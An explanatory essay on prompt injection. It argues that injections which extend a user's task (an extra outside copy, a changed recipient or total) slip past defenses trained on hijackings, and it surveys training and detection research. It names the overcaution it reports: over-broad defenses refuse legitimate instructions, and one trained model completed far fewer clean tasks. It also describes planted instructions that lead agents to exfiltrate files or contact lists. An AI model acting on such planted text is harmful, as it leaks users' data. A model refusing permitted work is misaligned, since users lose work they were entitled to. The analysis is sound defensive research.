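# Why prompt injections that extend a legitimate task evade defenses built against hijacking

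## Prompt injection, and the difference between replacing a task and extending it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that reads like an instruction and puts it where the software will find it, and the model acts on it. In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters for AI agents, the attacker has no access to the system and instead places the text in a web page, email or file that an agent later opens during ordinary work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's screening model approves it for interview.

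A textbook prompt injection makes the agent drop the user's task and pursue another goal. But an injection can also leave the task in place and add one plausible step or alter one detail. Whether defenses miss this second kind more often than the first is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one distinguishes the two.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls. *Mind the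 Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle for agents that browse the web, where the program sends the model the content of the current page and the original task at each step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice and email the summary to a colleague. The model first calls a tool that returns the invoice's text, then makes a second call to send the email. When it decides what the email says and who receives it, its prompt contains both the user's request and the invoice, so whoever wrote the invoice has written part of the prompt.

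The program marks each passage to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers train models to obey the developer and the user over anything in a tool result, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. But the markers are also text in the same stream. David C contrasts this with a database, where a properly built query guarantees that the engine never executes what a stranger types into a form. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything that came before, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

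In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent the source of a passage. They wrapped identical web text in each role label and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal state. Only the label varied, so the probe could not rely on differences in the text. They then relabeled real user messages as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probes still classified these messages as user text with a probability of 76 to 88%, and never gave "tool output" more than 20%. The messages' style affected the models' internal representation of their source more than the label did.

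The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file of secrets while it summarized a web page, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. This helps explain how tool text can steer a model, at least in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. But the command was the same every time and unrelated to the page, so the experiment does not test whether a request closer to the user's task would succeed more often.

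### When an instruction in a document is an attack

Many documents contain instructions that an agent ought to follow. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) use a recipe as their example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. If the user asks a cooking assistant to follow the recipe, the line about baking at 350°F is a legitimate instruction from an outside source. A defense that treats every instruction in outside text as an attack will stop the agent from completing such tasks.

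Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They generated 4,200 pairs of work emails and ran each email under two user requests, one that authorized only reading and summarizing and one that authorized a reply, so whether replying was right depended only on the request. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model without special training against injection, replied in over 97% of cases when the user had authorized it and in about half the cases when the user had asked only for a summary.

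Whether something is an injection depends on its author's authority, which the text alone cannot establish. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) states that the author of a web page has authority over the page's content, but that this gives the author no right to redefine the user's task. Definitions consistent with this principle cover instructions that add to the task as well as those that replace it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the term to instructions placed in outside content to make a model do something its user didn't request. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes the model as following the attacker's instructions "instead of (or in addition to)" the system's.

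### Four injections in one invoice

Now put planted text into the invoice. The attacker could be after any of these results:

- The agent abandons the summary and sends the user's contact list to a stranger.
- The agent summarizes the invoice and emails the colleague as asked, and also deletes an unrelated file from the user's drive.
- The agent does the task as asked, and also sends a separate email with a copy of the summary to an outside address.
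- The agent takes no extra step, but the summary gives a lower total than the invoice does, or the email goes to somebody other than the colleague.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, each with two labels. Three of them compare the injection with the user's task, and these are enough to tell the invoices apart.

An injection is on-topic when it seeks an unauthorized change to the information or actions involved in the user's task, and off-topic when it turns the agent to some other subject. An injection can be off-topic even if it uses the same tool as the user's task. Chang and colleagues discuss a case from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, in which the user wants a bill paid and the attacker wants a different transfer that discloses which music service the user subscribes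 to. The human label was off-topic, but a language model tested as an automatic annotator chose on-topic. Chang and colleagues also treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as separate topics, and they allow an agent's provider to set the boundary to suit its own application. Two studies that report results on "on-topic" attacks can therefore define the term rather differently.

Chang and colleagues also separate injections that change which actions the agent takes from injections that change only the details of those actions. The first kind adds, removes or replaces an action. The second changes a recipient, amount or stated fact inside an action the user authorized. *CounterSteer* (2026) makes much the same division in its tests, between a call to a tool the attacker chose and attacker-chosen content in an argument of the legitimate call, and ranks the tool call as more severe. Two injections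 that both send the summary to an outsider can fall into different categories. If the agent sends the copy in a separate email, that is an added action. If it puts the outside address in the recipient field of the email it was already going to send, that is a changed detail, because there is still only one email.

The last distinction is whether the attacker intends the user's task to finish correctly. In a task-preserving injection, the attacker wants the task to succeed alongside the unauthorized effect, while in a task-disrupting one, the attacker wants it left unfinished or wrong. The label depends on what the attacker intended, not on the outcome, so an injection is still task-preserving if the agent sends the outside copy but fails to email the colleague. An injection meant to produce a false total is task-disrupting, even though the user sees a finished summary and a sent email.

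| Result the attacker wants | Topic | Action or detail | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list sent, summary abandoned | Off-topic | Added action, in place of the authorized ones | Disrupted |
| Unrelated file deleted as well | Off-topic | Added action | Preserved |
| Separate copy sent outside as well | On-topic | Added action | Preserved |
| False total or wrong recipient | On-topic | Changed detail | Disrupted |

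In the deleted-file row, the injection adds an action unrelated to invoices but leaves the original task intact. Chang and colleagues' rules explicitly count an unrelated extra action as task-preserving unless the planted text directs the agent not to finish the job. They give the same two labels, off-topic and task-preserving, to a documented attack on the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

This matters because "extends the task" is used loosely to mean both that the injection keeps the user's task going and that it stays on the same subject. If a detector catches the stolen contact list but misses the outside copy, it may have reacted to the unrelated subject or to the abandoned task. The deleted file helps distinguish these explanations because that injection changes the subject but keeps the task going. If the detector catches it too, the subject was probably the cue; if not, the cue was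 probably the abandoned task. The strict terms are therefore worth keeping. Task replacement, or hijacking, is the contact-list case. Task extension is the outside copy, an added action on the same subject that the user did not authorize.

Shapira and colleagues introduced the term "task-aligned injection" for planted text phrased as helpful guidance on the user's task. Despite the similar name, this differs from an injection that extends the task, because only the phrasing is aligned. They used it to switch on the user's camera and steal local files, among other actions, which are unrelated to a task such as summarizing a web page.

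Formal definitions have the most trouble with injections that change a detail of the task. Siu and colleagues count something as an indirect injection only if the instruction came from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The deleted file meets both conditions. But one of their own examples is a recipe page that names which stored payment method to use for the groceries. They call this a security violation, yet paying for the groceries serves the task, so their definition would seem not to count it as an injection. The invoice email with the wrong recipient raises the same difficulty, because emailing the summary serves the task even if the user never authorized that address.

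### Measuring success and cost

Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task. As *SecOPD* (2026) notes, the two "are not mutually exclusive". Suppose the agent processes the invoice that asks for an outside copy in ten separate runs. The colleague gets a correct summary in nine of them, and the outsider gets a copy in four. Attack success is 40%, utility under attack is 90%, and at least three runs served both the user and the attacker. A hijacking that works as designed cannot produce that overlap, because the agent abandons the summary.

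Definitions of utility under attack differ on whether to count runs in which both the user's task and the attacker's succeed. The original *AgentDojo* definition counts a run only if the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the two tasks separately, so a run can count for both. If all four leaked summaries in the example also reached the colleague, utility under attack is 90% when the tasks are checked separately and 50% under the *AgentDojo* definition. *DefenseComposer* (2026) also counts tool calls that change something in the outside world, such as sending a message or editing a file. This measure can detect attacks that only partly succeeded, though authorized steps can make the same kind of call.

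A defense's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that it wrongly flags. A filter that blocks 3 of 20 clean invoices, perhaps because they include payment instructions, has a false-positive rate of 15%. A related measure, benign utility, is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for security work, shows why both attack success and benign utility matter. On a set of *AgentDojo* tasks, one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4 of 64, but also reduced completed clean tasks from 23 of 32 to 13 of 32. Another guard allowed 2 of 64 attacks and reduced the number of completed clean tasks by one.

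### Where a defense can act

A defense can intervene at four places in the loop:

- In the model's training, developers teach the model not to obey instructions in tool results.
- At the incoming text, a filter reads the invoice before the model does and blocks it or removes suspicious passages.
- During the run, a drift detector looks for signs, in the model's internal state or its sequence of actions, that it has left the user's task.
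- At the proposed action, a check compares each tool call with what the user authorized before the program carries it out.

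## Why defenses built against hijacking would be expected to miss extensions

Wherever a defense sits in the agent loop, it has to separate what it should stop from what it should let through. Its builders usually draw that line with examples of attacks and harmless inputs, or with a written definition of an attack. The reason to expect trouble with extensions lies in what those examples and definitions contain:

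1. A defense learns, or its builders write into it, whatever separates its attack examples from its harmless ones.
2. When the attacks pursue goals unrelated to the user's task, crude signs are enough: a foreign subject, a command to disregard the task, a request that is harmful on its face.
3. A task extension can lack all of these signs.
4. So the extension falls on the harmless side.

A defense could fail in this way and still score perfectly against hijacking. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who wants a public workshop announcement written from planning notes. The notes give a 10 a.m. start and contain the organizer's private phone number, which the user wants left out. An attacker could try to make the assistant print one irrelevant word instead of the announcement, write an announcement with an 11 a.m. start, or write an accurate one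 that includes the phone number. A system might reject the irrelevant word because it obviously abandons the task, yet accept the other two because they are still announcements.

Gong and colleagues pick a correct outcome *y*, a measure of how much other outcomes differ from it, and a radius ε. They define "near targets" as the incorrect or harmful outcomes within ε of *y*. Suppose one system rejects every bad outcome and another rejects only those farther than ε from *y*. Both systems get the same score on a test whose targets all lie outside the radius, no matter how many targets it includes. Both the wrong start time and the leaked number are near targets, so the category covers changed details as well as task extension.

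### Aligned and misaligned instructions

OpenAI's Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They did not want models to ignore every lower-ranking instruction, so they divided these into aligned and misaligned instructions. An aligned instruction has the same constraints, rules or goals as the higher-ranking ones, and the model should follow it. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. A misaligned instruction either opposes the higher-ranking ones or is "orthogonal" to them, such as asking the car bot about fluid dynamics. The model should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

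Three of the four invoice injections are easy to classify. Sending the contact list and abandoning the summary opposes the user's request. So does reporting a false total or writing to the wrong person, since the user wanted the invoice's real contents to reach a named colleague. Deleting an unrelated file is orthogonal. Sending a copy of the summary to an outside recipient is harder to classify, because it opposes nothing the user said but is too closely related to the task to be called orthogonal. One can still call it misaligned because the user wanted only the colleague informed, but the user never stated that limit.

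The difficulty becomes sharper in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper that defines the hierarchy as a rule about sets. Each instruction corresponds to the set of responses that would satisfy it. The model starts with all possible responses and works down the ranking, keeping at each step only the responses that also satisfy the next instruction. If none would remain, it discards that instruction. A lower-ranking instruction therefore applies whenever it is compatible with the ones above it.

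Applied literally, this rule lets the outside copy through. The user's request allows any run in which the colleague gets an accurate summary, including runs in which an outsider gets a copy too. The rule also lets the deleted file through, which the 2024 definition would have excluded as orthogonal. It blocks the contact list, the false total and the wrong recipient, because no run can satisfy both the user and the attacker. Under the set rule, an injected request is blocked only if it conflicts with the user's task, whatever its subject. A developer can close the gap with a higher-ranking instruction that forbids any action the user did not request, and Guo and colleagues do expect developers to set limits on what an agent may do, but the protection then comes from that instruction and not from the set rule.

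Wallace and colleagues' training data was stricter than their definitions. They assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result is misaligned, and they trained the model to answer as if the planted text were absent. They also held that a task such as summarization has no aligned instructions. Under that assumption, all four invoice injections are attacks, including the extension. Yet the same paper lists a web link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score as an example of an aligned instruction. Wallace and colleagues leave refining the blanket assumption for later. Once developers relax it, someone has to decide which instructions in a document are aligned, and that decision is hardest for extensions.

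### Why the text alone cannot decide

Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that says to send the completed report to the address below. That sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that reads only the document must classify the sentence the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More training data or a larger model cannot fix this, because the filter's input doesn't include the user's request.

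This problem is smaller for hijacking. Hardly any user would authorize sending a contact list to a stranger, so a filter that always blocks such a request will almost always be right. An extension might instead ask for a copy to be sent to some address, which is ordinary office business. A text-only filter can roughly estimate from the document how often users authorize a kind of request, but for extensions that estimate is much weaker evidence of whether this user did.

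Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent has exactly the same information in two situations, but an action is appropriate in the first and inappropriate in the second, where an attacker has imitated the first. The agent must take the action with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore wrongly blocks the action in the first with probability 1 − *p* and carries out the attack in the second with probability *p*, so at least one of these errors has a probability of one half or more.

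For a text-only filter, the two users with the same document are such a pair. A defense that also reads the user's request can tell them apart. But without a trustworthy way to check the claim, it still can't distinguish two identical invoices that say the colleague wants a copy sent to an outside accountant, when the claim is true in one and forged in the other. The theorem doesn't prove that such pairs exist in any given deployment. It rules out a perfect text-only filter wherever users differ as in the first example, but it doesn't show that extensions are undetectable.

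Access to the user's request may still not be enough. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) also observe that whether an instruction is malicious depends on the user's query and the surrounding context, and that most filters examine only the untrusted text. Their detector represents each sentence by its embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and by the change the sentence makes to the embedding of the whole request and document.

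But the labels in their training set never depend on the user's request. Liu and colleagues had a language model write the user requests and the attack goals in separate calls, then paired every request with every injected version of the document. They labeled inserted sentences malicious and original sentences harmless, whatever the request. The detector receives the user's request as input, but no training example has a sentence that is malicious under one request and a legitimate instruction under another.

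### Looking like an injection, or following from the task

He and colleagues extend the criticism beyond filters. They argue that the security decision at each step is whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. The defenses they examined check instead whether the retrieved text looks or behaves like an injection. These defenses include warning markers around outside text, classifiers, hidden tests of how the text affects the agent, and trained models. None of them compares the proposed action with the user's task. Because an attacker can rewrite the retrieved text but not the task, He and colleagues train their own agent to reason from the task before it acts.

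The failures they demonstrate come from rewording a fixed attack goal, so these failures do not show what happens when the goal itself moves closer to the task. Their argument still applies, because an extension also gives a defense little to react to in the text. Their replacement test requires the planned tool calls to be derivable from the user's task alone. The outside copy rightly fails that test, but the test can't identify a false total, because the user's request doesn't contain the total and the agent has to take it from the invoice.

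Some defenses and benchmarks define attacks in a way that leaves out extensions, so the gap exists before any model is trained. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) defines the attack as making an application accomplish an injected task "instead of the target task", and *PIArena* (2026) keeps that formulation. *PIArena* also lists injected advertisements among the malicious outcomes, although an advertisement could easily appear in an otherwise complete summary. The guard model instructions in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) count text on a web page as divergent only if acting on it would pull the agent away from what the user asked. A guard model that followed them faithfully would allow the outside copy.

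### How well the steps hold

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for the claim that defenses learn whatever separates their examples, in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They trained GPT-3.5 on data built using Wallace and colleagues' method and gave it rules about which requests to refuse. They then added a sentence telling the model to disregard those rules, either in the user's message, where it has no authority, or in the system message, where it does. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The untrained model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. Training seems to have taught the model to react to the sentence and give less weight to who wrote it. But a system message that sets rules and then cancels them is an odd test, and one could defend either response.

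In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to treat the user's text as data. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers barely changed, because it had learned which types of task to obey. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but further tests exposed a second shortcut: the model tended to obey whatever was nearest the start of the prompt. Both experiments concern system and user messages, so they apply to tool results only by analogy. Guo and colleagues designed their newer training set to discourage such shortcuts. It includes varied tasks and harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those requests counts as a failure. The first step is therefore better read as a tendency that careful data can weaken.

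*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that a detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may be recognizing attack wording without showing whether the injection controls the model's response.

Whether crude signs are enough to detect an attack depends on which attacks the builders collected. Following earlier studies, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the goal of printing the word "Hacked" because a program can measure success by searching for the word. That goal is unrelated to almost any task a user might set. Such goals are easier to check than, for example, whether an emailed copy was authorized, which requires knowledge of the task. But some training attacks are different. Wallace and colleagues had a model generate injections by reinforcement learning, and one of them was a request to add a link to the answer. Because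 the user's question still gets answered, that attack is much closer to an extension than to a hijacking.

It seems safe to say that an extension can lack the crude signs. Many will still have one, such as an unfamiliar address or an abrupt command in the middle of an invoice, and a defense may catch those for reasons unrelated to authorization.

The conclusion is the weakest step, because hijacking examples are also consistent with the much broader rule of ignoring every instruction in outside data. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors typically apply something close to this rule, flagging any input that contains an instruction. This hardly lowers their scores on existing benchmarks, because those benchmarks contain almost no legitimate instructions. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) adopts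 the broad rule on principle, treating any intention to follow an instruction from untrusted data as the sign of a successful injection. A defense that follows this rule stops the outside copy as well as the contact list.

So the harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. If they contain no instructions, a defense can learn the broad rule and stop extensions, but if they contain helpful instructions related to the user's task, an extension will resemble them. In their three-way scheme, for example, Jia and colleagues call an instruction misaligned if it attempts to override the intended task and aligned if it is consistent with that task. The outside copy overrides nothing, so it is closer to the aligned class as these definitions are worded.

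As with the recipe, the broad rule does harm when the task needs the instructions it discards. In Jia and colleagues' example, a writing assistant calls a grammar tool that returns advice such as using the active voice, and a detector that blocks the advice defeats the purpose of the call. Wallace and colleagues expected that never following lower-ranking instructions would badly damage a model's ability to follow instructions, and later experiments have measured the harm. It should vary greatly by task and be close to zero for a plain summary.

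The broad rule doesn't cover everything either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Because the approval is a claim rather than an instruction, an agent that ignores all instructions may still act on it. If the agent also ignores such claims, it will disregard genuine approvals.

Builders can also write rules that cover extensions explicitly. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) has instructions to treat tasks beyond the user's as a sign of injection, and to report any planted instruction it finds even when the agent has done the user's task correctly. The four-step argument doesn't apply to such a defense, at least not to its written rules. Only tests can show whether the model behind the monitor reliably recognizes an additional task.

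### Wishes the user never stated

All of this assumes that what the user authorized is definite. Often the user hasn't specified it, and developers want agents to handle that. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a framework in which a model working as an agent fills in missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Suppose the user says "deal with this invoice" and the invoice includes a request to send a confirmation to the vendor's accounts office. Users would differ on whether they wanted the agent to send it.

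Some of this uncertainty disappears with more evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user delegates a kind of work without listing what is excluded, and then a request outside that scope arrives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests with no earlier interactions, and 7.0% after it had seen a few legitimate requests within the scope. For GPT-5.4 the drop was smaller, from 36.2% to 24.5%. In many of these cases, the agent had lacked evidence about the scope.

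Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about what is appropriate, and their theorem takes a standard of appropriateness as given. If two users type the same words, have the same history and want different things, no defense can be right for both unless it asks them. So a test that labels the vendor's confirmation an attack will count as "misses" some actions that some users would have wanted. Few people would dispute that label for a copy sent to a stranger.

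### What the argument predicts

The argument is about defenses, so the comparison that matters is between a defended and an undefended agent. An undefended model may well favor requests close to its current task, and that preference alone would make extensions succeed more often. The argument needs the gap to widen, at least in relative terms, when the defense is added. It also makes more specific predictions:

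- With wording and placement held fixed, a defended agent should comply more often as the injected request comes closer to the user's task. A flat result would count heavily against the argument.
- Training on hijackings should reduce hijackings more than extensions, and adding extensions to the training data should narrow the difference. If both fall equally, the model has probably learned either to ignore all instructions in data or to judge authority properly. Tasks that depend on a document's instructions can tell these apart, since only the model that ignores everything should fail them.
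- Benchmarks should consist mostly of off-topic goals. If they already contain many extensions and defenses still do well on them, crude signs cannot explain the good scores.
- Detectors that read only the incoming text should miss more extensions than hijackings, and making them strict enough to catch extensions should raise their false-positive rate on legitimate instructions.
- A drift detector should miss the outside copy more often than the contact list, and its response to the deleted file should indicate which cue it relies on.
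- A check that compares each action with what the user authorized should catch an added email however relevant it looks. It should do worse on a changed detail when the correct value appears only in the document the attacker wrote.

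## Training experiments: what models learn from examples of hijacking

If a defense learns only what separates its attack examples from its harmless ones, a model trained on hijackings should resist hijackings better than extensions, and adding extensions to the training should narrow the gap. Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) came fairly close to testing this in *LOCALALIGN*. They further trained a model that had already learned to reject unrelated requests, using requests whose answers resemble the correct one. Their work builds on three earlier methods, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, and tries to fix a problem caused by how those methods build their training examples.

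### Preferring the user's answer

*StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, which put the trusted command and the outside data in separate fields. Reserved tokens mark the fields, and a program in front of the model keeps attackers from using them. StruQ trains the model on inputs with a command planted in the data field, and the correct answer is always the answer to the trusted command. Training lowers the loss −log p(y⁺|x), where x is the whole input including the planted command, y⁺ is the answer to the trusted command, and p(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer.

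This loss depends only on the right answer. A language model can give so many different answers that raising the probability of one does little to lower the probability of any particular other, including the one the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on both answers, using direct preference optimization, a standard technique for teaching models human preferences. Its loss is

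L = −log σ( β·log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β·log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here y⁻ is the answer to the planted command. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. β is a positive constant, 0.1 in these experiments, that sets how much a given change counts. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

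At the start, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training lowers the natural log of y⁻'s probability by 20 and leaves y⁺'s probability unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.13, and it keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

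To make a training pair, Chen and colleagues took two random samples from a public dataset of instructions and answers and inserted the second sample's instruction into the first sample's data. In their example, the user wants a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the planted text asks whether dinosaurs exist. The function is y⁺ and the answer about dinosaurs is y⁻. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to label anything. But because the pairing is random, almost every injection is off-topic. The paper's threat model allows for planted instructions that are relevant to the user's, but the training data would contain them only by chance.

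Every planted command in the tests asked for the single word "Hacked". On two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, attacks that used heavy computation to search for effective input succeeded up to 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, and 1% and 8% against SecAlign. So learning from the attacker's answer helped a great deal against unfamiliar wording, but the goal in testing was as unrelated to the user's task as it had been in training.

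### What Meta-SecAlign's models learned

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign training reduced the share of clean *AgentDojo* tasks that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. One cause was that SecAlign placed every injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent whose system message also contains instructions, the last one is the user's request. For example, the model returned nothing when asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment.

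Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also has the model write its own training answers, so that training doesn't push it toward another model's style. With self-written answers in both cases, moving the injections raised clean task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. (The second figure is above the untrained model's because training also removed two faults in how this particular model called tools, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish.)

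The injections were always in the same position and the model learned that position, which is direct evidence that a model learns whatever separates its examples. Chen and colleagues fixed that shortcut but did not control the subject of the injections. In their running example, the user asks for an omelette recipe and the planted text is a question about the origins of yoga. A model could fit such data equally well by learning to ignore commands in the data field or by learning to prefer the answer that suits the user's request. Both rules reject the yoga question, but they may give different results when the injection is a request to email a copy of the user's own summary.

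A good deal of evidence suggests that the models learned something broader than "reject yoga". The training set consists of about 19,000 generic text tasks, none involving agents, but the 70-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on *AgentDojo* fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. On InjecAgent, a set of about 1,000 cases with planted instructions to call a tool of the attacker's choice, it fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. The model could also still work with commands as text. When Chen and colleagues asked it to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out, it paraphrased them correctly 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the untrained model. We would expect that last result under either rule, however, since the user also requested the paraphrase.

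The form of the loss is another reason to worry about extensions. Suppose the safe response to the invoice request emails the colleague and stops, while the compromised one emails the colleague and then sends a copy outside. The two responses are identical until the first one ends, so the shared part cancels out of the loss and leaves only the choice between stopping and going on. A pair like this would train exactly the decision that an extension exploits. A recipe and an essay on yoga, however, differ from the first word, so only the token that ends the recipe, one among perhaps hundreds, bears on whether the model should continue with something else. The agent results show that the training transfers further than this might suggest, but not how far it transfers to a second step on the same subject.

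### LocalAlign and the nearly right answer

Gong and colleagues illustrate their criticism of Meta-SecAlign-style training with a weather forecast. The user asks a true-or-false question about whether the forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day, and the right answer is "True". The planted command in a training example might ask for a multiplication whose answer is "98". To respond correctly, the model only has to notice that "98" doesn't answer a true-or-false question. A real attacker might try to make a shopping assistant recommend "Product 3" when it should recommend "Product 1". The wrong answer then has the same form and subject as the right one.

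The idea is close to the near targets in *On Task, Off Track*. In the terms used for the invoice, Product 3 is a changed detail, because the assistant still makes the one recommendation the user asked for and takes no additional step.

An injection can also match the conversation in wording while asking for an answer unrelated to the user's task. Ma and colleagues surrounded a command to print one word with text that suited the conversation, in a set built from 1,000 tool-use dialogues. GPT-4o, now an old model, followed the command in 91.4% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 60.5%. These attacks are still hijackings because only the surrounding text was on-topic and the goal was still unrelated, whereas LocalAlign changes the goal itself.

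Gong and colleagues tested whether closeness matters on a model with the SecAlign defense, using data similar to the training set. They embedded the user's prompt joined to the correct answer, did the same with the attacker's answer, and measured the distance between the two embeddings. Over 6,133 samples, this distance had a correlation of −0.22 with the log-probability that the model would produce the attacker's answer, so the model tended to be more likely to give answers that were closer to the correct one.

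That relation is weak. The squared correlation is 0.05, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in likelihood. Answer length could also produce some of the relation. Short answers change a prompt's embedding only slightly, so they tend to look close together, and they tend to have higher total probability because fewer token probabilities are multiplied. The measurement also covers only a defended model. An undefended model might show the same slope, in which case the defense would not explain it.

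#### How the method works

Gong and colleagues make the attacker's answer harder to reject instead of searching for the most effective wording of each planted command and training on the result, because the search would take too much compute. They estimate that this approach would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, whereas their ordinary training takes 2.5 hours on two GPUs.

Training starts with a model already trained by an existing method such as Meta-SecAlign. This model already tends to give the right answer, so answers close to the right one are plausible mistakes. A model then reads the user's command and the data and writes a new command that belongs to the same broad kind of task, applies to the same data, and calls for a meaningfully different answer. The answer to this new command becomes y⁻. In the forecast example, the new command asks whether the forecast suggests rain, so y⁻ is "False".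 The training input contains the original command, the forecast and the planted question about rain, and the model being trained has to learn to prefer "True" to "False".

The requirement that y⁻ answer an actual command is meant to protect the model's usefulness. If training penalized every answer close to the correct one, the model might stop responding to real changes in the data, such as a different forecast that should change its answer.

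Some generated answers land closer than others, and LocalAlign gives the close ones more weight. It uses the margin m, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the attacker's. Within each batch of training examples, it computes z = (mean margin − m) / standard deviation, and then replaces the constant β in the loss with

β = 0.1 · e^(tanh z)

The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so β stays between about 0.037 and 0.272 and no single example can dominate.

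Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.82 and "False" 0.11, so the margin is about 2. If the batch has a mean margin of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, z is 1.5 and β is about 0.25. A pair in the same batch with a margin of 16 gets a β of about 0.04. At the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy still agree, the push on each pair is proportional to β, so the forecast pair gets more than six times the push of the easy one. A pair with a high β also counts as settled after a smaller change, so the extra weight matters most early on.

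#### Results

On AlpacaFarm, whose tasks resemble the training data, simple attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time against undefended Llama 3.1 8B, 1.44% after Meta-SecAlign, and 0% after LocalAlign. Because that leaves little room for improvement, the results on six datasets unlike the training data are more informative. The table below gives attack success rates for the same model on those datasets, using the most successful of several wordings of each attack. The third column of figures is for a version of LocalAlign that uses ordinary SecAlign-style pairs instead of the near targets.

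| Dataset | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign without near targets | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Qasper (questions about scientific papers) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% |
| InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| SEP (separating commands from data) | 91.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
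| Open-Prompt (task hijacking) | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two columns are the most relevant to hijacking and extension. Attacks succeed at fairly similar rates across the datasets without a defense, but at rates from zero to 45% with Meta-SecAlign. HotpotQA and Qasper were not unusually easy to attack without the defense, so their high rates with it come from the defense transferring badly. As the argument predicts, the defense widened the gap between hijacking and extension. It stopped almost every attack on Open-Prompt, which consists of hijackings, and did worst on questions about documents, where a wrong answer can look very much like the right one.

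But the datasets differ in more than closeness. Qasper has long documents, and HotpotQA requires the model to combine several passages, which Gong and colleagues suggest is why LocalAlign still fails more there than elsewhere. They do not report how close the attacker's answers were on each dataset, so readers can't compare closeness with attack success across datasets.

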